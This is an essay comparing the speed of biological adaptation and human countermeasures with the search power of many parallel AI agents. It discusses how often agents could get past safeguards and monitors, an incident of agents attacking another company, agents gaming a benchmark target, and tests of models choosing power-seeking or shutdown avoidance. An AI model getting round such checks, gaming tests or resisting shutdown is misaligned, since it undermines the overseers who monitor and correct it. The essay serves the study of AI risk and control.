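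The first Omicron vaccine took nearly as long as the original COVID-19 vaccine, even though adapting an existing vaccine should be much faster. The WHO named Omicron on 26 November 2021, and Britain approved an adapted vaccine 262 days later, on 15 August 2022. The original had taken only a quarter longer. The new vaccine targeted BA.1, which other forms of Omicron had replaced months earlier.

At the end of June 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration advised COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers to target BA.4 and BA.5, the Omicron subvariants then spreading. It authorized the resulting boosters on 31 August, relying on animal data and human trials of the BA.1 version rather than waiting for human trials of the new one. Manufacturers had begun preparing earlier, so the work took longer than two months. Still, much of the delay seems to have come from deciding what to target and how much testing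 to require.

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make such responses routine by having accurate tests, a first set of treatments and a vaccine ready for large-scale production within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the latest assessment, says this is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later stage of human trials since the previous assessment. Research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and 29% for the other priority diseases in the 2024 financial year, and the United States made further cuts in 2025.

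Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would have come too late for Omicron in England. If the 100 days had started when the WHO named the variant, the vaccine would have been ready on 6 March 2022, more than two months after Omicron had reached 90% of infections. The 100 days also exclude the time it takes to recognize a threat and, once a vaccine is ready, to get doses to most people.

AI might shorten development. The secretariat mentions its use in designing vaccines, finding new uses for existing drugs and monitoring diseases. But vaccine design already takes days, so speeding it up would save very little time. Saving more time would require faster trials, regulation and manufacturing, but the secretariat reports little recent progress on the arrangements that let researchers run trials and regulators review products quickly.

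New pesticides take far longer to develop than vaccines. Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026) reports that bringing one to market takes an average of 11.4 years and $307 million, according to a study for CropLife International, which represents pesticide companies. The industry has an interest in showing that regulation is burdensome, but the reported wait has fallen slightly, from 12.3 years for products launched between 2014 and 2019, according to Food Industry Network's *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process*. Breeding resistance into the crop is no quicker. A new genetically modified crop trait now takes 16.5 years, up from 13.1, according to *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* by AgbioInvestor, the firm that did the study.

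Developing a new antibiotic is usually estimated to take 10 to 15 years. CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* describes the WHO's conclusion that the drugs in human trials and those approved in the past seven years are together insufficient for existing resistant infections.

These long development times do less damage if companies start new projects regularly. A firm that began one pesticide project every year, and succeeded each time, would eventually launch one product a year even though each took 11.4 years. Farmers would run out of effective products only if pests evolved resistance to them faster than new ones arrived. The WHO has a similar worry about antibiotics, that too few useful drugs are in development to replace those that are failing.

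### Deployment

Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial six days after authorization. Giving half the world's people at least one dose took nearly 11 months, until about the end of October 2021. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of that year, so for most people there, deployment took longer than development had.

The harm from a delay depends on the disease. The 7-1-7 Alliance cites modelling that suggests starting vaccination 15 days into an outbreak, instead of after the usual delay, would reduce cholera cases by about 80% and meningitis cases by about 35%. Even a poor district can run a quick campaign. During a 2024 measles outbreak in Nimba County, Liberia, health workers met the full 7-1-7 target and raised vaccination coverage from 74% to 97%. The outbreak had 113 cases and no deaths.

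If another product is already on sale, farmers can switch to it almost immediately, at the next spraying.

### Who is faster

Diamondback moths evolved resistance to diamide insecticides faster than people developed them. Chemists first made flubendiamide, one of the two original diamides, in 1998, and it went on sale in Thailand about nine years later, in 2007. Troczka and colleagues report that Thai moths showed evidence of resistance within 18 months of its launch. By 2011, moths from one Thai district could survive about 26,600 times the dose that killed susceptible ones. (*Diamide insecticide resistance in transgenic Drosophila and Sf9‐cells* also gives 18 months but says resistance first emerged in the Philippines, and Hawkins and colleagues say it took less than two years.)

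In early trials of nevirapine given on its own, resistant HIV largely replaced the original virus within two to four weeks. Doctors took much longer to counter this resistance. The first HIV drug, zidovudine, became available in 1987, but three-drug combinations became standard treatment only in 1996.

Other organisms have taken decades to evolve resistance. Doctors began using the antibiotic vancomycin in 1958, but researchers did not report high-level resistance in enterococci, gut bacteria that often infect hospital patients, until the late 1980s. Great Lakes fishery managers also began using the chemical TFM in 1958, to kill the larvae of the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish. Sixty years later, nobody had confirmed resistance to TFM in the field.

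| Threat | Adaptation time | Countermeasure | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treated with one drug | 2 to 4 weeks | Three drugs together | 9 years at first, days now |
| Omicron in England | 5 weeks to reach 90% of infections | Adapted vaccine | 9 months |
| H3N2 influenza, subclade K | Under 7 months to predominate | Updated vaccine | About 13 months |
| Diamondback moth and diamides | 18 months to first resistance | New insecticide | 11.4 years |
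| Enterococci and vancomycin | About 30 years to first reports | New antibiotic | 10 to 15 years |
| Sea lamprey and TFM | Over 60 years, if at all | New pesticide | 11.4 years |

The comparisons are rough because the adaptation times have different end points. Omicron's covers nearly a whole country, while the moth's ends at the first resistant population. The response times are for people starting from scratch, although companies may already have another product in development. But the differences are large enough that better measurements probably wouldn't change which side was faster in most rows.

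### Control without winning the race

People can control some of the fast-adapting organisms in the table, which suggests that slow adaptation isn't the main reason they cope with evolving threats. HIV is the clearest example. In an untreated patient, it acquires every possible single-base mutation many times a day, yet people who reliably take three suitable drugs can keep it suppressed for decades. The virus would need several mutations at once to resist all three drugs, so doctors don't have to respond to each new mutant.

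HIV also shows that this protection depends on finding the right measure. Researchers have failed to develop an HIV vaccine in about four decades of trying, partly because the virus changes the proteins that antibodies recognize. The virus has escaped the immune responses that vaccines produce but not a good combination of drugs, although its mutation rate is the same in both cases.

Some measures don't depend on any detail that a mutation could easily change. Handwashing removes resistant bacteria from a nurse's hands about as well as susceptible ones. In England, reported MRSA bloodstream infections fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to under 1,000 in 2012–13, after hospitals came under pressure to improve hygiene, screen patients and take more care with catheters. These measures didn't require a new antibiotic every time the bacterium changed. Some of the fall may have had other causes,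 such as the decline of one of the main strains.

Resistance can also reduce an organism's fitness. Resistant diamondback moths in one Brazilian population had lighter larvae and laid fewer eggs than susceptible moths. When researchers stopped exposing that population to diamides, its resistance fell from more than 27,000-fold to 4,000-fold in three generations. Resistance in a Chinese strain fell from about 2,000-fold to 25-fold. Farmers could exploit this by temporarily switching insecticides, but they couldn't rely on it everywhere, since a strain from the Philippines stayed highly resistant without exposure.

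The diamondback moth has evolved resistance to 93 insecticides. Troczka and colleagues estimate that it causes $2.7 billion in crop losses each year, and that control measures cost a further $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion. The moth is manageable in that farmers still grow cabbages, but they bear these costs every year because it adapts faster than people respond.

### Why measles has not escaped its vaccine

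Measles is a better test of the premise because its vaccine has lasted so long. The virus stores its genes as RNA and copies them inaccurately, as influenza does. The United States licensed the first measles vaccines in 1963, and most measles vaccines used today descend from a virus that researchers isolated in 1954. They still protect against every known strain, whereas influenza vaccines need frequent updates.

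Generation time can't explain why manufacturers update the influenza vaccine so much more often than the measles vaccine. One measles infection leads to the next in about 12 days, compared with about three for influenza. If measles escaped its vaccine as influenza does, but four times more slowly, manufacturers would have had to change the measles vaccine several times since 1963.

The explanation probably lies in the virus's surface proteins. Antibodies stop measles mainly by attaching to its H protein, which the virus uses to grip human cells. They attach at several separate sites, some of which overlap with the parts that grip cells. A mutation there may hide the virus from some antibodies but also make it worse at infecting cells. When virologists altered the sites in the laboratory, human antibodies still neutralized viruses that kept at least one of the main sites. Antibodies against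 a second surface protein, F, add protection. Influenza's main surface protein tolerates changes much better where antibodies usually attach.

A measles virus gains almost nothing by changing one site, so selection doesn't favour the intermediate steps. Suppose, for illustration, that escape from immunity required specific mutations at five sites at once, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per copy. The probability of all five in one copy would be 10⁻²⁵. If 10 million people caught measles each year and each produced 10 billion copies of the virus, there would be 10¹⁷ copies a year, and one with all five mutations would arise about once in 100 million years. The wait would be shorter because some viruses already carry one or two of the mutations, but longer if the combination made the virus unable to infect cells.

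Measles fits the premise in the sense that adaptation time, as defined here, includes the wait for the variant to appear, and for measles that wait is evidently longer than any response time. But the wait isn't long because measles mutates slowly. It mutates as quickly as other viruses that do escape, but few of its mutations would help it do so. Making the search a thousand times faster would reduce the illustrative wait from 100 million years to 100,000, which would still leave ample time to respond. An organism that is controllable only because it breeds slowly would no longer be controllable if it bred a thousand times faster.

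The success of the measles vaccine offers only limited reassurance about how well people respond to fast-evolving threats. Nobody chose the structure of the virus's H protein, and the early vaccine developers didn't know that it would keep the vaccine effective for over 60 years. Durable vaccines are also the ones that become famous, so measles and smallpox are not a random sample of these responses. A representative sample would also include HIV and influenza.

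Measles can still cause outbreaks without evolving, because a vaccine works only if people receive it. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that the disease resurged across the Americas in 2025. The 7-1-7 Alliance says that outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases are becoming more common, and links this to vaccine hesitancy, misinformation and increased travel.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

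People eradicated smallpox very slowly. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred 181 years later, in Somalia in 1977. The WHO's intensified campaign took up only about the last decade of that period. The virus had plenty of time to evolve a way to escape the vaccine, if it was capable of doing so.

Several features of the disease made eradication possible:

- The virus infected only humans, so it had no animals to survive in once people were immune.
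- Nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognizable rash, and survivors did not go on carrying it.
- The vaccine contained a whole related virus, which gave the immune system many targets to recognize.
- A freeze-dried version survived hot weather, and health workers could give it with a simple two-pronged needle.

Smallpox's slow spread from person to person helped health workers contain it. People usually fell ill about 12 days after infection and spread the virus mainly after that, while vaccination in the first few days after contact could still prevent the disease. Health workers could therefore find a patient, trace their contacts and vaccinate them before many became infectious. This slowness in transmission is separate from how quickly the virus could evolve around a vaccine.

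Rinderpest is stronger evidence against the premise than smallpox, because it was a fast-mutating RNA virus, closely related to measles. Smallpox was a DNA virus and copied its genes more accurately than measles or influenza. Rinderpest killed huge numbers of cattle, but veterinarians had an effective and durable vaccine from around 1960, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

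### Where slowness buys decades

The premise is right about some organisms. A sea lamprey takes at least five years to go from egg to spawning adult, so 60 years of TFM treatment spanned at most about a dozen generations. A diamondback moth in the tropics can complete a generation in two or three weeks, so it had roughly 26 to 39 generations in the 18 months that diamides remained effective in Thailand. If a resistant variant starts at one in a million and its ratio to susceptible individuals doubles each generation, it needs about 20 generations to become the majority. That is about a year for the moth and at least a century for the lamprey.

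TFM may have remained effective for reasons besides the lamprey's slow breeding. Lampreys are also far less numerous than moths, and resistance might require several mutations or greatly reduce a lamprey's survival or reproduction. But generation time alone is enough to explain a delay of decades in resistance, and managers would lose that protection if lampreys bred as quickly as moths.

A smaller difference in generation time may have affected how quickly diamides failed in different parts of the Philippines. More than two years after their launch, they still worked well in the cool highlands of Benguet but were failing in warmer Cebu. Troczka and colleagues suggest this may be because the moth's life cycle is shorter in warm weather. But Cebu's farmers also depended heavily on diamides and grew cabbages and related crops continuously, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

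Variants that need several changes can also take decades to appear, even in organisms that breed quickly. Enterococci resist vancomycin with a set of genes that rebuild part of their cell wall. One mutation can't create that set, and they probably acquired it from other bacteria. Resistance took 30 years to appear, partly because the change was difficult and partly because doctors used little vancomycin at first. Chloroquine resistance in malaria parasites was also slow to appear.

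People don't always use the time they gain. Researchers noticed chloroquine-resistant malaria in Southeast Asia in the late 1950s, and it reached East Africa about two decades later, in 1978. By 1972, Chinese scientists had isolated artemisinin, the basis of the drugs that eventually replaced chloroquine. Yet the WHO did not recommend artemisinin combinations for countries with resistant malaria until 2001, about four decades after resistance was first noticed. Many African countries kept using chloroquine long after it had begun to fail.

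## What many copies of an AI agent change: attempts, variety and iteration time

People had decades to respond to resistance in sea lampreys and malaria parasites. AI agents could search much faster, because a company can run thousands of copies of one agent at once and each copy can try again within minutes. But copies of the same agent tend to fail in the same ways, so the number of solutions they find may grow much more slowly than the number of copies.

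### From mutations to attempts

The wait for a mutation depends on population size, mutation rate and generation time. Each has a rough counterpart in AI agents:

| Microbes | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Population size | Number of copies running at once |
| Mutation rate | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Generation time | Iteration time |

*E. coli* miscopies its DNA at about the same rate whether or not the error would be useful, but an agent's chance of success may be nearly 100% on one task and zero on another.

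A resistant bacterium also has to survive and multiply before it matters to a patient, which is why the earlier formula for the wait included a factor of 2*s*. An agent that breaks into a computer system can do harm the first time it succeeds, so that factor drops out:

wait ≈ iteration time / (number of copies × chance of success per attempt)

This gives the average wait for the first success. Whether the successful method then spreads depends on whether other agents can pick it up.

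An AI agent can finish an attempt and start another within minutes or hours, and it can take notes or revise its plan. Its underlying abilities change more slowly because they depend on the model's weights, the numbers its developer sets through training. The weights normally stay fixed while agents use the model, so these abilities change only when the developer replaces it, usually after weeks or months. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

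A new model can change the chance of success for every copy at once, as if every bacterium in a patient acquired a new mutation rate on the same day. In one test, models rerun the code behind published research and confirm its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later.

Pausing training delays the next model, but by itself it does not slow the attempts made by agents already running on the current one. OpenAI, for example, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another company.

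### How many agents companies run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Its agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If both numbers cover the same agents, each running agent made a decision at least every 80 seconds or so on average.

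Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Infobae reports that by October this had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock for each researcher. At peak times, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

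These agents often succeed, but not reliably. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

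All of these figures are self-reported, and they look less impressive if an agent has to be dependable. In the September data, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

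The figures show that tens of thousands of agents can run at once, so the numbers in the following example are at least possible. We can't infer from an agent's success at assigned work how often it would find a harmful strategy.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attempt at something harmful succeeds once in a million tries, and 30,000 agents each make 100 attempts a day, or one every 14 minutes. Together they make 3 million attempts a day, and about three succeed. A single agent at the same pace would take about 27 years, on average, to succeed once.

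If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. For the 30,000 agents, this gives a 95% chance of at least one success in the first day. For the single agent, it gives a chance of one in 10,000.

The average wait for the first success changes with *p* as follows, still at 100 attempts per agent per day:

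| Chance of success per attempt | One agent | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 27 years | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 27,000 years | 11 months |
| 1 in a trillion | 27 million years | 900 years |

In the first row, about 30 of the agents succeed on their first try, so the wait is the length of one attempt, and more copies can't shorten it.

A strategy that needs two steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, falls in the last row of the table if an agent has to get both right in the same attempt. That would take about nine hundred years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. But if an agent can tell that the first step worked, and all the agents then start from there, each step takes about eight hours. The second case resembles the *Ace* gene of fruit flies, where each mutation helped by itself and the triple mutant arose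 within decades.

### Shared weights and shared blind spots

The arithmetic holds only if attempts are independent, but copies of one model have identical weights. If the model lacks some knowledge or always misreads a certain kind of error message, every copy does too.

Suppose there is an even chance that a task is beyond the model altogether. The chance of success after *n* attempts is then

½ × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

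which never exceeds 50%, however many copies run.

This may not be visible in the average success rate. If a task is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and each attempt at a possible task has a two-in-a-million chance of success, the 30,000 agents succeed about six times a day when the task is possible. The average over both cases is three successes a day, but the chance of no successes on the first day is about 50%, compared with 5% if the attempts were independent and had the same average.

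Repeated failure is evidence that the agents can't do the task, whereas a population's expected wait for a mutation stays the same however long it has already waited. If the 30,000 agents fail for a whole day, the chance that the task is possible for them falls from 50% to about 0.25%, so there is little point in running the same copies for another day.

How much repeated attempts would help therefore depends on how OpenAI's 46% success rate is spread across tasks. Ten attempts would solve 99.8% of tasks if every task had a 46% chance of success on each attempt, but only 46% if agents always succeeded at those tasks and always failed at the rest. The true figure is presumably in between, but the published averages don't show where.

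Studies of repeated sampling, which means giving a model the same problem many times, suggest that extra attempts help. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt a set of software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. Successful attempts were easy to pick out because automatic tests could identify a correct repair. The model is long outdated, so the improvement from extra attempts matters more than the exact percentages.

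A mixture of easy and hard problems can explain why returns fall. Suppose a third of problems have a 50% chance of success per attempt, a third have a 1% chance, and a third have a chance of one in 10,000:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 15 and 20 percentage points. Attempts at any single problem are independent in this example, but the easy problems soon run out and the rest need far more attempts. If some problems were impossible, the curve would flatten below 100%.

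Copies can still differ in what they try. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and agents have different instructions, tools and information. If 30,000 agents do different jobs, they will meet a much wider range of situations than if they all receive the same request. An operator can also mix different models, although models that learned from similar text may still share some blind spots. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that varied answers only help if some of them are right.

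Shared weights can also make a harmful ability appear in many places at once. If one copy can reliably get past a particular safeguard, every other copy probably can too as soon as it meets it, without having to learn the method from the first. Resistance to warfarin similarly arose separately among rats in different parts of Britain.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Rare events become routine when agents take a billion actions a month. Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they take effect, and CNA reports that the system blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. That amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day, though some of them may have been harmless. A developer who had tested only 1,000 decisions beforehand would have had about a 2% chance of seeing even one that the system would block.

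Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such events from small tests. For each request (a "query"), they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, called the *elicitation probability*, rather than recording whether one occurs. This probability isn't zero, but it is very low for most queries, so much of the danger comes from the few worst, and a larger collection of queries is likely to contain worse ones.

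The forecast works in three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how quickly the probability rises as queries become rarer.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries that the model will receive in use.

The curve comes from the statistics of extreme values, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. It implies that −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability for the worst query in a set, shrinks by the same factor each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). Then −log *p* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore work 1.7% of the time, although none of the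 1,000 tested worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had one model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely other models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst query, including those with much smaller test sets, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the worst query's probability, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases.

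A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be useful here, though that is a large error for most purposes. If the true wait for a harmful success is eight hours, an operator given any forecast between 48 minutes and 80 hours could still see that a monthly review would be too slow.

The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, which told a model to act as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They then used multiple-choice questions to test which instructions led it to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is closer to ordinary deployment, where most users aren't trying to cause harm, but a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does with real tools.

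Making more attempts can compensate for lower average quality. The researchers compared two models at writing harmful queries on a fixed budget, and in one case the cheaper model produced the more harmful query because the budget covered ten times as many of its attempts. But they only considered attackers who don't learn from their failures, and assumed that queries in real use would resemble those in the test. An agent that notices which approach nearly worked could succeed much sooner than their forecasts imply.

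Jones and colleagues cite work by John Hughes and others, which found that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards rises predictably with the number of attempts. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts would still let through about 10 out of 10,000.

### What extra spending buys

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how quickly the returns to an agent's search fall. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so above the horizon it is cheaper to pay a person.

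The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated the cost of human work by interviewing two of the most successful contributors and using an AI model to assess the effort behind every record. A 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so human research is also a search with many failed attempts.

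METR then had six AI models try to beat record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone with 32 specialized processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. Afterwards, METR reran each reported improvement at least 40 times to check that it was real.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have made training about 4% faster.

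The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The agents' results with their own budgets don't depend on this estimate.

GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, or one every 11 minutes on average if its run lasted the full five days. That is close to the 14 minutes assumed in the earlier example. But the speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Most of GPT-5.5's variants were different combinations of a few settings, so they were worth far less than 650 different ideas.

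METR compares research to picking apples to explain why running an agent twice doesn't give twice the improvement. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, its first run picks most of the apples there and its second finds few left. A person who can reach higher has more to pick, even if each apple takes longer. The newer models kept making progress with larger budgets, but each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, much as ever larger increases in a bacterial population are needed to speed up adaptation by the same amount.

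Making many attempts also produces false successes. Training time varies slightly from run to run, so the best of several hundred results is likely to include some luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Other agents found shortcuts that met the target without improving the training method in general, such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the required standard. An agent that searches quickly therefore needs a reliable test of success, which takes time to carry out.

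METR's results may understate what agents can do now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Record 78 also already included some improvements found by agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. And the experiment measured agents working alone, although researchers usually work with them.

A later METR investigation was more favourable about people and AI working together. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative,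 so outsiders can't properly judge METR's conclusion. The conclusion is compatible with the NanoGPT results, because staff said the gains came mainly from AI helping people rather than from agents working alone.

Naam is more sceptical about large numbers of agents, concluding from the available experiments that the gains from adding agents to a hard problem grow logarithmically at best. He also notes that OpenAI's use of AI per researcher, measured by the amount of text processed, rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress.

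These diminishing returns apply mainly when many agents work on one difficult problem. If there are 10,000 separate problems of ordinary difficulty, each agent can take a different one, so the number solved rises in proportion to the number of agents. For example, an attacker with 10,000 copies may gain little from the last one when trying to break into a single well-protected bank, but could use all of them to break into 10,000 badly protected computers.

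### The cost of an attempt

If an attempt costs one dollar, a success that happens once in a million attempts costs a million dollars on average. The 30,000 agents would find one every eight hours and spend $3 million a day. If GPT-5.5 used its full budget in the NanoGPT test, each of its variants cost about $15, and at that price a success would cost about $15 million.

OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth. Few criminals could afford to match that level of use across a whole company.

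Cost may not limit agents for long. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the newest models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. But the philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that costs could grow faster than the length of task an agent can complete, which would make the best agents less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

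We can infer little about the cost of very unlikely successes from low costs on tasks that agents complete half the time. If each attempt costs 3% as much as hiring a person who would succeed, repeated attempts are cheaper only when at least one in 33 works. If one in a million works, a success would cost on average 30,000 times as much as hiring the person.

The cost of running many agents protects people from deliberate brute force better than from accidents. A company that runs 30,000 agents to write software has already paid for their work, so if one of them gets around a restriction while trying to finish its job, the harmful attempt costs nothing extra. Similarly, bacteria produce resistant mutants in the course of ordinary growth.

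### Waiting for feedback

Iteration time includes the wait for a result. A program that tests a password gets an answer almost immediately, but somebody who sends a fraudulent email may wait days for a reply. If each of the 30,000 agents has to wait a week for feedback before trying again, they can make 30,000 attempts a week instead of 3 million a day, and the average wait for a one-in-a-million success rises from eight hours to about 33 weeks.

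More copies shorten this wait only if they can try at the same time, which they can't do when each step depends on the result of the last. A plan with five week-long steps of this kind takes at least five weeks, whether one agent or a million work on it. Physical experiments also need laboratories and materials, which an operator can't copy as easily as software.

Some results take even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports Anthropic's observation that even an AI able to improve itself could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. An agent might predict these results with a simulation, but it would depend on the simulation being accurate.

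Feedback can be slow even inside an AI company. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI says computing power also limits its research, and might matter more as other obstacles disappear. Review slows an agent only if the agent has to wait for approval before continuing, so an operator who removes that requirement also shortens the agent's iteration time.

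Iteration time is therefore likely to fall most in purely digital tasks, such as finding flaws in software, where an agent can often test an idea immediately, get a clear result, and try again without anyone's approval.

### Search that isn't blind

Agents that reason may need far fewer attempts than blind guessing would. Suppose an agent has to find a six-digit code. Guessing blindly without repeats takes about 500,000 guesses on average, even if a badly designed lock reveals which digits of each guess are correct. An agent that reasons can notice this flaw and find the code within ten guesses by trying each digit in all six positions at once.

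In the formula, reasoning raises the chance of success per attempt. Raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand shortens the wait as much as running a thousand times as many copies. One agent making 100 attempts a day would then need ten days instead of 27 years. Reasoning also weakens the comparison with bacteria, since an agent that reasons is no longer a blind optimizer and may be dangerous without being very fast or numerous.

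The NanoGPT test included both kinds of search. While GPT-5.5 tried hundreds of combinations of settings, it also examined records of how long each step of training took, worked out where time was being lost, and found a better way to load data. That reasoning made the improvement more like a human contribution than a lucky mutation. The maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the agents' improvements.

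Reasoning can also end a search too soon. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected it in both cases, though they knew that AI had written it and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after weak tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

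If a promising mutation dies out by chance in a population of bacteria, it will arise again at the same rate as before, so one failure doesn't rule it out. But an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach is hopeless may never try it again, and if its copies reason in the same way, they may all abandon it too.

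## Whether AI agents inherit and select improvements

Thirty thousand AI agents can make three million attempts at a task in one day and be no better at it the next day. Repeated attempts lead to adaptation only if something keeps the improvements and passes them on, so that later attempts can build on them. AI agents can already do this in several ways. People control most of these, and researchers disagree about how long that will last.

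### Why many attempts are not enough

Suppose one change in 20 makes a program 2% faster and the other 19 do nothing. An agent that tries 2,000 changes, each on a fresh copy of the original program, will find about 100 improvements, but its best version will be only 2% faster. If the agent instead keeps each improvement and makes its next change to the improved version, the program will end up about seven times as fast, assuming useful changes don't run out.

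Bacteria keep beneficial mutations because each daughter cell inherits its parent's DNA. An agent that starts a task with fixed weights and an empty memory inherits nothing from the copy that did the same task yesterday.

Whether agents inherit improvements matters little if a single success does the damage, but it matters a lot if success takes many steps or if people respond with a countermeasure that the agents then have to get around. For example, doctors could keep using the same antibiotic indefinitely if resistant bacteria did not pass on their resistance.

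Hendrycks points out that AI agents can inherit improvements without reproducing. An agent can change its own strategy and keep what works, or it can imitate an earlier agent.

### Four channels of inheritance

| Channel | Who controls it | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on successful runs | The model's developer | Weeks to months |
| Shared notes or memory | Whoever decides what the agents can read and write | Minutes |
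| Edited prompts and code | Whoever runs the agents | Minutes to hours |
| Copied weights | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Minutes |

These are rough times for passing on a change. Finding out whether the change is any good can take much longer.

Retraining is slow, but it reaches every copy of the next model. The developer collects runs in which agents succeeded and trains the model to make similar actions more likely. If some runs succeeded through an unnoticed shortcut, training reinforces that too. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier models, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before.

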